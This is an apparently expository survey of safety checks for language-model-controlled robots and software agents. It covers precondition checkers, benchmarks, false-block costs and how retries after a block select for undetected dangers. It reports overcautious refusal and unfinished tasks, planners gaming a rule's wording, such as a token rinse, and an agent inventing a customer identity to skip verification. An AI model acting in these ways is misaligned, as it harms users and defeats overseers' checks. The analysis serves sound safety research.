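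A record of past events can sometimes fill the gap. Let $m$ mean that raw meat is on the board, $v$ that vegetables are on it, and $c$ that the robot is washing it. The LTL rule

$$\Box\bigl(m \rightarrow (\neg v\;\mathcal{W}\;c)\bigr)$$

keeps vegetables off the board after raw meat until the robot washes it, without any predicate for bacteria. However, someone has to think of the rule, and it doesn't cover the knife, the gripper or the counter, which can carry the same bacteria.

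### The qualification problem

Listing every condition on an action was a known problem long before language models. McCarthy called it the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). His example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, unbroken and fit each other. People can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who objects that the boat might leak and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

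His answer was to replace the endless list with a default: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. For moving block $x$ onto block $y$ in situation $s$, he writes

$$\forall x\,y\,s\;\bigl[\,\forall z\;\neg\,\text{prevents}(z, \text{move}(x,y), s) \rightarrow \text{on}(x, y, \text{result}(\text{move}(x,y), s))\,\bigr].$$

Other statements describe particular obstacles, such as another block lying on top of $x$. *Circumscription* adds the conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If a new fact reveals another obstacle, the program withdraws its conclusion. McCarthy notes that the conclusion is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts.

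A precondition checker treats its list of conditions as complete whenever it passes an action. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987), Ginsberg and Smith instead attach to each action a set of constraints that could block it. They argue that this avoids difficulties in earlier solutions, but someone still has to supply the constraints.

Some lists of rules are useful despite the qualification problem. McCarthy points out that in a puzzle, a convention excludes anything the text doesn't mention or imply, so the conjecture becomes a valid inference. A simulator is similar, because its code determines everything that can happen there. Engineers can also make a real workplace more like a puzzle. A robot that handles one type of part in a locked cell should not meet cats, children or unfamiliar chemicals. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification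 Problem*, describes listing all the preconditions as "difficult or impossible", but in such a cell it may be difficult and still possible. This assumes that nobody leaves the door open.

Testing can limit the total risk from unlisted hazards without identifying them. If a robot completes $n$ independent runs without causing harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability $p$ of harm per run satisfies

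$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot completes 3,000 test runs without causing harm, its rate of harm is probably no more than about one in 1,000 runs. This assumes that later runs resemble the tests and that the testers would notice any harm. They would miss, for example, food poisoning that began a day after the robot served a meal.

### SIMMER's kitchen

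Lu, Zhang and Zhang released SIMMER in June 2026 to measure two kinds of failure. An *immediate failure*, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge, violates a precondition and would normally stop the robot. A *latent failure*, a term they take from safety engineering, is a planning error that violates no precondition and whose harm appears only later.

SIMMER is a text-based model of a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, drawn from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 extracted the actions and objects and drafted their definitions, which people then corrected. An egg, for example, is grabbable and breakable, counts as protein, and starts in the fridge raw, whole and dirty. The actions and objects allow about 46,800 plausible interactions, compared with at most 23,009 in VirtualHome and about 594 in ALFWorld by a similar count.

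The software that runs the plans, called the executor, works in two phases. In the first, it checks each action's preconditions, records any violation as an immediate failure, and updates the state. The update includes changes that no precondition tests, such as contamination spreading by contact. In the second phase, after the last action, it searches the final state for contaminated, undercooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. In simplified form, it treats the salad as follows:

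| Step | Preconditions | Change that no precondition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Met | Board becomes contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | None |
| Slice vegetables on the same board | Met | Vegetables become contaminated |
| Serve the salad | Met | None |
| Final search | | Finds contaminated food, a latent failure |

Some latent failures are reversible. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add the salt later. Lu, Zhang and Zhang class the contaminated vegetables as irreversible because no later action can undo the transfer of bacteria. Their executor accepts contaminated food if the robot cooks it before serving, so "irreversible" here means that the robot can't make the vegetables safe to serve raw in the salad, though it could throw them away and start again.

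### Results for six models

In March 2026, Lu, Zhang and Zhang had six models each write a complete plan for each of 100 cooking tasks. The table shows the percentage of plans in each category, and a plan can contain several kinds of failure.

| Model | Error-free | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
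| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |

A model with fewer immediate failures doesn't always have fewer latent ones. GPT-5.4 had fewer plans with immediate failures than Claude Opus 4.6 but almost twice as many with latent failures. The most common latent failure was failing to track how contamination spreads. Models also left out precautions that recipes rarely mention, such as washing dirty eggshells, and didn't turn off the oven once the food was ready.

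These figures probably understate what current systems can do. Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Lu, Zhang and Zhang ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting and turned reasoning off for Llama and Qwen. The executor also counts harmless slips, such as trying to open a fridge that is already open, as immediate failures.

"Error-free" also has a narrow meaning, because the final search covers only the hazards its designers chose. A dish containing something a guest is allergic to could pass. Whether a failure is latent depends on which rules the checker has. If an engineer added "the board is clean" to the preconditions for slicing vegetables, slicing them on a dirty board would become an immediate failure that an ordinary checker could block.

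### Better precondition checks, more latent failures

SIMMER also directly tests re-prompting. In two of the methods that Lu, Zhang and Zhang tried with GPT-5.4, the executor reported the state after every action. These were ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result, and Inner Monologue. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

| Method | Immediate | Latent | Error-free plans |
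|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ProgPrompt | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Plan, then one review | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Foresight prompt | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

With ReAct, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose by nearly 80%. The feedback contained no sign of latent failures, and Lu, Zhang and Zhang think the extra actions from replanning created more opportunities for them. A robot with a good precondition checker may therefore seem much more reliable while causing more latent failures, such as contaminated food.

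The foresight prompt instructs the model to work out the state before each action, check the preconditions, predict the effects and look for hazards. It reduced latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, both models also used more reasoning with this prompt than in the original test, so the prompt may not account for the whole reduction. The prompt also names some of the hazards that the executor checks for, including using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables.

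Lu, Zhang and Zhang then tested parts of the prompt separately. Tracking the state of the kitchen reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. The safety checks halved latent failures to 0.55 but barely changed immediate ones. To avoid latent failures, GPT-5.4 apparently needed a prompt to look for particular hazards.

### SafeGate: looking for hazards before planning

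*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (April 2026) argues that a check based on written constraints can catch only what its engineers thought of. Its system, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for hazards in each new request before planning begins.

The model fills in a table called a *hazard analysis matrix*. Its three rows cover the request alone, the request in its surroundings, and the person the robot is serving. Its four columns cover physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The columns are adapted from international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. For each hazard, the model estimates how severe it is and whether precautions could prevent it. The model also lists missing information.

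Software then matches the hazards to a library of templates. People write these templates, each of which contains the precautions for one kind of hazard. Ordinary code applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. Reject the request if it involves a severe hazard that no precaution can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether precautions could prevent a severe hazard.
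3. Defer if a hazard matches no template, until someone writes one.
4. Defer if information critical to safety is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure that it has correctly identified a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the request.

Deferring usually means asking the user a question. If the request is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter, for example, SafeGate might need to ask how old she is. If SafeGate authorises the request, it combines the precautions from the matching templates into a contract of guards and invariants, which its plan checker enforces, and *abort conditions*, which halt the robot if they become true. The software also gives a warning if a precaution uses a predicate outside its vocabulary.

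The sixth rule resembles McCarthy's default, because SafeGate goes ahead unless a known fact prevents it. If the language model overlooks a hazard, none of the first five rules will apply to it.

### How far to trust SafeGate's zero

The main test used 230 robot requests labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. Two language models also judged the requests directly.

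| System | Safe requests authorised | Unsafe requests authorised | Ambiguous requests deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate's designers also built the test. SELP and RoboGuard were designed to make plans follow rules, not to judge requests, and the SafeGate paper notes that SELP assumes its tasks are safe. SELP's 26% therefore shows that a request can be unsafe even when the plan obeys the stated rules, but it doesn't show that SELP failed to enforce those rules. In RoboGuard's own tests, only 4.3% of harmful requests led to harmful behaviour, compared with the 39% it authorised in SafeGate's test.

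Such differences between tests are common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety benchmarks ranked 12 models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which gave no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike.

GPT-4o alone is a fairer comparison, because SafeGate uses the same model. Both stopped every unsafe request, but SafeGate authorised far more of the safe ones. The matrix and fixed rules seem to prevent many false blocks. But part of the gain may come from asking fewer questions. Judging by the percentages, there were 46 ambiguous requests. The right response to these was to ask, but SafeGate deferred on only 13. The paper suggests that SafeGate could resolve some of the others by reasoning.

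The test used 100 unsafe requests, so SafeGate's false-pass rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit). In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. That test contained no safe tasks, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. The paper reports no success rates for its trials on a real robot.

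### Hazards the robot has to notice

SafeGate receives a written description of the scene, but a robot may discover a hazard only after it starts work. In one task from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to put an apple on a plate, but it can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet. The benchmark has 161 household scenarios with 388 such risks in a physics simulator. The agent sees camera images and chooses one action at a time.

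*IS-Bench* checks each safety condition at the point in the task where it applies. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, a check of the final state would find nothing wrong, but *IS-Bench* counts this as a failure because the plate had to be clean first. About a quarter of the conditions are precautions the robot must take before a risky action, and the rest are steps it must take afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

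Lu, Chen and colleagues gave the agents either a general reminder to consider safety or the exact list of conditions to satisfy. The table shows the share of relevant conditions that the agents met.

| Model | All conditions, reminder | All conditions, list | Precautions beforehand, reminder | Precautions beforehand, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 91.2% | 16.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 92.2% | 30.3% | 100% |
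| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.6% | 87.6% | 23.5% | 91.2% |

The agents could nearly always take a precaution when someone had named it, but they rarely identified one on their own. Some of the difficulty was visual. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 47.8% of the risks before planning, and 65.7% when boxes were drawn around the objects in view. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably identify more risks.

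A third prompt instructed the agents to identify the risks before planning. On average, this raised the share of conditions met by 9.3 percentage points and lowered task success by 9.4 points. GPT-4o's task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8%, while the share of tasks it completed safely stayed at 33.8%.

### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

Noticing a hazard still doesn't ensure a safe plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) gave nine models a complete written description of each scene, so the test didn't depend on vision. The benchmark covers 41 causes of harm, such as wiping a hot stove burner. In one part, the models judge 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. In the other, they plan 243 longer tasks in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards and 96 objects.

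| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions recognised | Best rate of safe, successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 44.9% |

The last column uses the most effective of five prompts for each model. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate judge of single actions, but fewer than a third of its plans were both safe and successful. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 93.4% of tasks but did so safely in only 35.8%. Giving it safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, and having it review its own plan, raised its safe success rate to 78.2%.

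These results support using a model as a separate checker for each action, since the models were better at judging hazards than at avoiding them while planning. A check before each action could still miss a final step that the robot omits. With the review step, 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks involved only hazards left behind, such as a stove left on. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their 41 causes may omit rare hazards, so a perfect score would not show that every hazard was covered.

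### A learned guard that looks at the scene

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models as separate checkers. Each model takes an image and a proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, what kind of risk it poses and which objects cause it. In one example, watering a plant is dangerous because it stands above a power strip, but moving the power strip away is safe. The training data contain 15,100 image-action pairs, including safe actions in hazardous scenes.

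A guard of this kind has no fixed list of predicates, so it could recognise a hazard that no engineer described. However, nobody can prove that it will always block a hazard, even one it was trained on. It also relies only on the camera image, so it can miss a hazard outside the frame, such as the lit stove in an example from Choi and colleagues. A board that was contaminated earlier may still look clean in the image. In these tests, general vision-language models often missed contamination but were better at detecting obvious dangers such as fire.

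On 329 real photographs, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 58.4% of actions correctly, and the larger EMBGuard model judged 54.3% correctly. Since 179 of the actions were risky, a checker that blocked everything would have scored 54.4%. EMBGuard did better on artificial images similar to its training data, judging 71.2% of actions correctly. People judged 85.6% correctly on a sample of the photographs, so the images usually contained enough information to judge the action.

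Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 83.3% of the safe cases. When Choi and colleagues had it check individual steps from *IS-Bench*, it detected 88% of the risky steps, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

### The price in false blocks

Most actions in an ordinary home are safe, so even a modest rate of false blocks can produce far more interruptions than accidents prevented. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. With the error rates from *CAPSafe*, the expected results would be:

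| Model used as the checker | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 102 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.6 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.2 | 222 |

Replacing Qwen3 32B with Gemini 3 Pro would stop about 1.5 more dangerous actions but wrongly block 158 more safe ones. There may be fewer false blocks in real use, because the safe actions in *CAPSafe* involve objects that could easily have been hazardous, and many household actions are easier to judge. But an owner whose robot stops this often may turn the checker off.

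Written rules have a similar cost. If each of 50 rules wrongly blocks one safe action in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a safe 20-step plan is

$$1 - 0.999^{50 \times 20} \approx 63\%.$$

Each rule seems harmless by itself, so engineers who test new rules one at a time could miss the problem.

One way to limit the cost is to be stricter about more serious hazards. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that an action is dangerous, $h$ the cost of the harm and $c$ the cost of a false block. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $p\,h > (1-p)\,c$, or

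$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a false block, the checker should block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing it. The threshold rises to 50% if the two are equally bad.

The models tested in *CAPSafe* were not consistently stricter with more severe hazards. Farag and colleagues sorted the hazards into four levels of severity, using ratings from two language models. The tested models generally detected hazards well at the highest level, but detection dropped at the level just below it, which includes putting an electronic device in water.

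## What planners do after an action is blocked

After blocking an action, most systems ask the planner for another. The new action may be safe, or it may be dangerous without breaking any written rule, so the check lets it through. A system that keeps asking until an action passes gives the planner repeated chances to propose one of these undetected dangerous actions.

### How retries select plans

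In a hypothetical example, 30% of a planner's proposals are safe, 60% break a written rule, and 10% are unsafe in a way the check can't detect. The check blocks every proposal that breaks a rule and passes the rest. If the planner gets only one attempt, the robot carries out an unsafe plan 10% of the time and does nothing 60% of the time.

Now suppose the system asks again after every block, and each new proposal has the same probabilities whatever came before. Let $v$ be the share of proposals that break a rule and $u$ the share with a danger the check can't see. The robot carries out an unsafe plan on the first attempt with probability $u$, on the second with probability $vu$, on the third with probability $v^2u$, and so on. The total is

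$$u + vu + v^2u + \dots = \frac{u}{1-v} = \frac{0.10}{1-0.60} = 25\%.$$

With a limit of $n$ attempts, it is $u(1-v^n)/(1-v)$. The result also depends on what the system does when the attempts run out.

| Policy | Safe plan carried out | Unseen danger carried out | Rule broken | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Three attempts, then reject | 58.8% | 19.6% | 0% | 21.6% |
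| Three attempts, then accept the last proposal | 58.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Unlimited attempts | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A quarter of the plans that pass the check are unsafe, however many attempts the planner gets. Retrying therefore leads to more unsafe actions, because the robot acts in some cases where it would otherwise have stopped. The check is still useful, since without it the robot would carry out an unsafe plan 70% of the time.

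This can happen even if the planner does not intend to evade the check. Choosing plans at random would give the same 25%, because the loop ends only when the check finds no fault. A less reliable check makes the effect stronger. If it also missed a tenth of the rule-breaking plans at random, unlimited attempts would lead to an unsafe plan about 35% of the time.

Feedback changes the assumption that every attempt has the same probabilities. If the shares become $u'$ and $v'$ after the first block, the total is

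$$u + v\,\frac{u'}{1-v'}.$$

An explanation that helps the planner understand the danger might change the shares to 80% safe, 15% rule-breaking and 5% unseen danger, which lowers the total to 13.5%. If the planner changes only the detail named in the explanation, the shares might instead be 40% safe, 20% rule-breaking and 40% unseen danger, which raises the total to 40%. If the planner keeps repeating the blocked proposal, the robot never acts.

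In robot tests by Zhu and colleagues, the share of approved actions that were safe depended on the planner. A fast vision model scored each proposed action, and the software blocked those with low scores. In simulation, 99.95% of approved actions were safe when GPT-6 Astra was the planner, compared with 98.60% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna with the same checker. If errors are independent, ten approved actions would include at least one unsafe action about 0.5% of the time with Astra and 13% of the time with Luna.

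### What robots did after a block

The best outcome is that the planner produces a compliant plan. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the planner proposed carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The software rejected the path, and the planner routed the cup around the laptop instead.

A block can also prevent an error that would have ended the task. Huang and colleagues tested their simulated lunar rover on a delivery to a stand that another container already occupied. When the rover could act on unverified assumptions, it sometimes released the cargo onto the occupied stand. The cargo fell to the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up, and only two of nine runs succeeded. When the software withheld the release until the rover had verified its preconditions, five of seven succeeded. Across all the rover's missions, a withheld release usually added one label reading, which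 took 5.7 seconds. The researchers had inserted a premature release in some runs of both kinds, so the success rates don't measure how often the planner would make this mistake by itself.

Robots also often leave the task unfinished. Zhu and colleagues included 21 simulated tasks in which the obvious plan is unsafe but a safe alternative exists, and ran each three times. The table compares the results with and without their safeguards.

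| Planner | Harmful runs | Safe and successful runs | Safe but unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 → 0 | 36 → 38 | 7 → 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33 → 4 | 27 → 31 | 3 → 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 → 6 | 23 → 34 | 26 → 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 → 9 | 4 → 6 | 14 → 48 |

The safeguards eliminated 20 harmful runs with GPT-6 Astra but added only two successes. With Gemini 4 Argon, they eliminated eight harmful runs and added 11 successes, so safeguards don't always leave many more tasks unfinished. Some of these changes probably came from the 13 written safety rules that the safeguards put in the planner's prompt, rather than from blocked actions. A run may also be unfinished because the robot failed at the task, not because the planner gave up.

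On the physical robot, two runs with the safeguards ended when the planner lifted the arm and then declined to move a cleaver around a person's hand. In three others, the robot moved a knife well away from the hand but never completed the handover. The same models didn't complete either task safely without the safeguards, so blocking can't be the main reason the tasks went unfinished.

A third outcome is a loop of rejected proposals. Huang and colleagues tested a stricter rule that required the rover to verify every precondition before every action. With accurate sensors, 328 of its 21,000 trials reached the limit on calls to the planner. In nearly all of these, the software had not established whether the gripper was empty or what it was holding. The rover needed an empty gripper to read a label, but to empty the gripper it needed a support verified as free. An exhaustive search of 30 such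 states found no valid plan for 29. The planner in these trials was a conventional search program, so the loops came from the rule and not from a language model's poor reasoning.

The rover's normal rule prevents this by letting it try a reversible action once based on an unverified assumption. If the attempt fails, the rover must check the assumption before relying on it again. When the sensors were accurate, no trial under this rule reached the call limit.

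A planner can also satisfy the wording of a predicate but not its purpose. If the rule about washing the cutting board after raw meat blocks a plan, the planner might add a one-second rinse in cold water. If the software counts any use of the "wash" skill as washing, the revised plan passes the check, but vegetables cut on the board may still be contaminated. No robot study seems to have counted such plans.

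Finally, the planner may replace the blocked action with another unsafe one, such as cutting the vegetables on a counter where the chicken has dripped. The nearest evidence is from the SIMMER kitchen, where feedback after each action nearly eliminated violated preconditions but raised the number of latent failures by almost 80%. That test was text-based and didn't trace individual dangers to particular blocks. Zhu and colleagues likewise don't report how many of the remaining harmful runs followed a rejected action. A direct test would have to compare each blocked action with what the robot did next.

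### *The Verifier Tax*

The most prominent evidence for unsafe detours comes from software agents, not robots. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle airline and retail customer requests by calling database tools. It ran each of 165 tasks three times for every combination of two small open models and three set-ups, a total of 2,970 runs.

In one set-up, the agent acted without a verifier. In the other two, the same language model also judged each proposed action before the software carried it out, and one of these verifiers had the company's policy rules in its prompt. The agent could make up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the software carried out the last one anyway.

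With GPT-OSS-20B, the policy-based verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals on retail tasks, but the agent completed only 0.6% of the retail tasks correctly and without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
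| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes after an action is blocked. Sah and colleagues put more weight on agents failing to recover from a rejection. Their data give almost no support to the first explanation and only a little to the second.

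Most of the supposed detours are invented identifiers. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The database returned an account, and the agent completed the task without verifying who the customer was. But this agent had no verifier, so it wasn't reacting to a block. In the other set-ups, the verifier's instructions required it to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, so invented names could pass on the first attempt. The 94.1% apparently leaves such searches out. This is a gap in the check, like the 10% of unseen dangers in the constructed example.

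Failure to recover from rejections explains less of the low completion rate than the paper suggests. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in runs with no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% in runs with rejections only, so a rejection alone doesn't seem to have made much difference. These figures include unsafe completions, though, and harder tasks may lead to more rejections. The paper also reports near-zero recovery from safety rejections in retail, but this is based on three cases.

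Long loops of rejected proposals were also rare. The verifier accepted the next proposal after a single rejection in more than 95% of 2,414 cases. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and one of them succeeded. The verifier gave the same reason each time in these runs, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

The simplest reading is that these two models rarely completed the tasks safely with or without a verifier, and that the verifier had instructions to approve a common violation. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", to the claim that enforcement reduces safe completion, because it relies on one study of limited quality in a narrow domain. Even that study doesn't show a reduction, since the safe completion rate with the policy-based verifier was the same or slightly higher in all four comparisons. The increase in computation was clearer,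 with the verifier agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues also hypothesize that a model trained on few refusals may make mistakes after one, and that each mistake puts it in a less familiar situation. The number of mistakes over $T$ steps could then grow in proportion to $T^2$ instead of $T$. The small gap between 21.3% and 18.7% is little evidence of this, but success fell to 7.7% in runs that had both a rejection and a tool error.

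### Checking the whole plan before acting

Newer models do much better on similar tasks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used the successor to the same benchmark. Without any checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks with no violations. The two studies differ in their rules and scoring, but safe completion below 5% is clearly not typical of stronger agents.

SOTERIA checks a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches, such as one for a reservation the customer can still cancel and one for a reservation that is too old to cancel. An automated prover tests whether every branch follows the rules and can reach an end. A branch may end in a halt, so the plan can properly refuse a request. If the proof fails, the planner gets the reason and up to eight retries to repair the plan.

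A separate monitor checks each tool call during execution, because the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see the plan's remaining steps and choose one. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation for this system, for unchecked agents, and for AgentSpec, a monitor that blocks calls but has no verified plan.

| Model | Airline: no checks | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: SOTERIA | Retail: no checks | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: SOTERIA |
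|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |

AgentSpec helped three of the four models on airline tasks but lowered the results of all four on retail tasks, some slightly and some substantially. A block seems more useful when the agent already has a verified way to continue. For Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, adding verification to an ordinary plan left safe completion at 32%. Reusable, pre-verified parts raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%.

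SOTERIA's agents committed no violations, but the test counted violations of the same rules the monitor enforces. He et al. also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Part of the gain may depend on the number of retries. With only three retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% on airline tasks over five runs with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance.

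Repairing a whole plan until it passes has the same selection effect as retrying an action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which one language model criticised household plans and another revised them. In 96.5% of cases, the process settled within three rounds, meaning only that the critic raised no more objections. The plans could still be unsafe, since the critic found at most 90% of the errors.

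Early checks are still valuable for robots, because a robot may have to undo earlier movements when an action is blocked. In one of Huang and colleagues' missions, the rover had already picked up its cargo when the software required it to read the label. The reading took 5.7 seconds, but putting the cargo down, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took more than eight minutes. Reading the label before picking up the cargo would have avoided most of that delay.

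### Explanations, limits and permanent halts

Systems differ in how much they tell the planner about a block. The Safety Chip explains which rule an action broke, and explanations cut repeated unsafe proposals by more than half in SafeTap. Zhu and colleagues' planner receives only the decision, without a reason or a score, although its prompt contains the safety rules. The prompt also instructs it to look again and propose something materially different instead of resubmitting the same action. Resubmission is risky because an unreliable check might approve the same action on a second try. Only the prompt forbids it, so a planner that follows instructions poorly could still resubmit.

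Software can also track what the planner has tried. In *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025), the system responds to a failed action by listing the actions whose conditions hold for the available objects. It records which alternatives the robot has attempted and includes the results in the next request. This makes the planner less likely to repeat a failed action, but the list depends on the written conditions, so anything they overlook also affects the list.

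A limit on repairs restricts both loops and the selection effect if the system rejects the plan once it reaches the limit. Sah and colleagues instead accepted the last proposal, which let them study what happened next, but on a robot this would defeat the purpose of the check. In the constructed example, accepting the last proposal raises the share of runs that end in an unsafe plan from 19.6% to 41.2%. People may also deliberately try to get harmful actions past a robot's checks. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) surveys this threat.

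The lunar rover has a stricter policy for irreversible actions that need approval from Earth. If Earth refuses, the planner can't ask again during that run. Otherwise, it could retry by repeating the request. If an approver wrongly agreed to 5% of dangerous requests, independently each time, a planner that asked ten times would have about a 40% chance of at least one approval.

In 28,000 simulated trials of a repair that needed approval from Earth, about half the requests were refused. The rover completed the repair in 14,022 trials and ended in a certified hold after a refusal in 13,965. A certified hold identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that the rover could not safely carry it out during the rest of the mission. The proof assumes that measurements are accurate and that the rover may take an irreversible action only after verifying its preconditions. In all but one of the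 28,000 trials under the rule that let it act on assumptions, the rover removed the part before receiving a reply from Earth.

A permanent halt makes sense only if the decision behind it is reliable. Zhu and colleagues allow the check on the original request to end a task, but not the checks on individual actions, because the fast models behind them sometimes make mistakes. If one of these models wrongly blocks a safe action, the planner can propose another, usually with only one more attempt, whereas a wrong permanent halt would end the whole task.

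In other designs, the response depends on the problem. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), two robots hold their positions if they get too close to each other or if the vision model's output has the wrong format. If a robot's predicted path leaves its safe corridor, the system triggers replanning.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists a fixed order of fallbacks for when no proposed action is acceptable. The robot brakes, then backs up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then asks the planner for a larger and more varied set of proposals, and finally calls a human operator. Asking for more varied proposals could make the selection effect worse, because they may include more dangers that the check can't detect. The paper also argues that developers should report how often a robot uses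 each fallback, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) make that distinction in their test in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner works towards a goal and replans whenever the safety filter brakes. They count runs that reach the goal without contact separately from runs that reach neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions. These counts include only runs that start on the same side of the obstacle as the goal, so that an impossible task doesn't count as excessive caution.

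## Checks on motion and on policies that output no named actions

The checks described so far need an action with a name. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, many times a second. The commands can be velocities of the robot's hand, joint torques or small changes of position, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe. In a constructed example, one command might be:

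```
(0.012, -0.004, -0.021, 0.00, 0.03, 0.00, open)
```

This moves the hand 12 mm forward, 4 mm sideways and 21 mm down, tilts it slightly and keeps the gripper open. The movement could be the start of picking up the salmon, pushing it aside or reaching for the knife next to it. A checker can't look up the preconditions of "pick up" because the command doesn't indicate that a pickup has begun. It also can't determine when to add the action's effects to its state estimate. Some VLAs output tokens, but each token stands for a small range of movement. SafeTap's shield has the same difficulty, since it needs a short list of possible actions.

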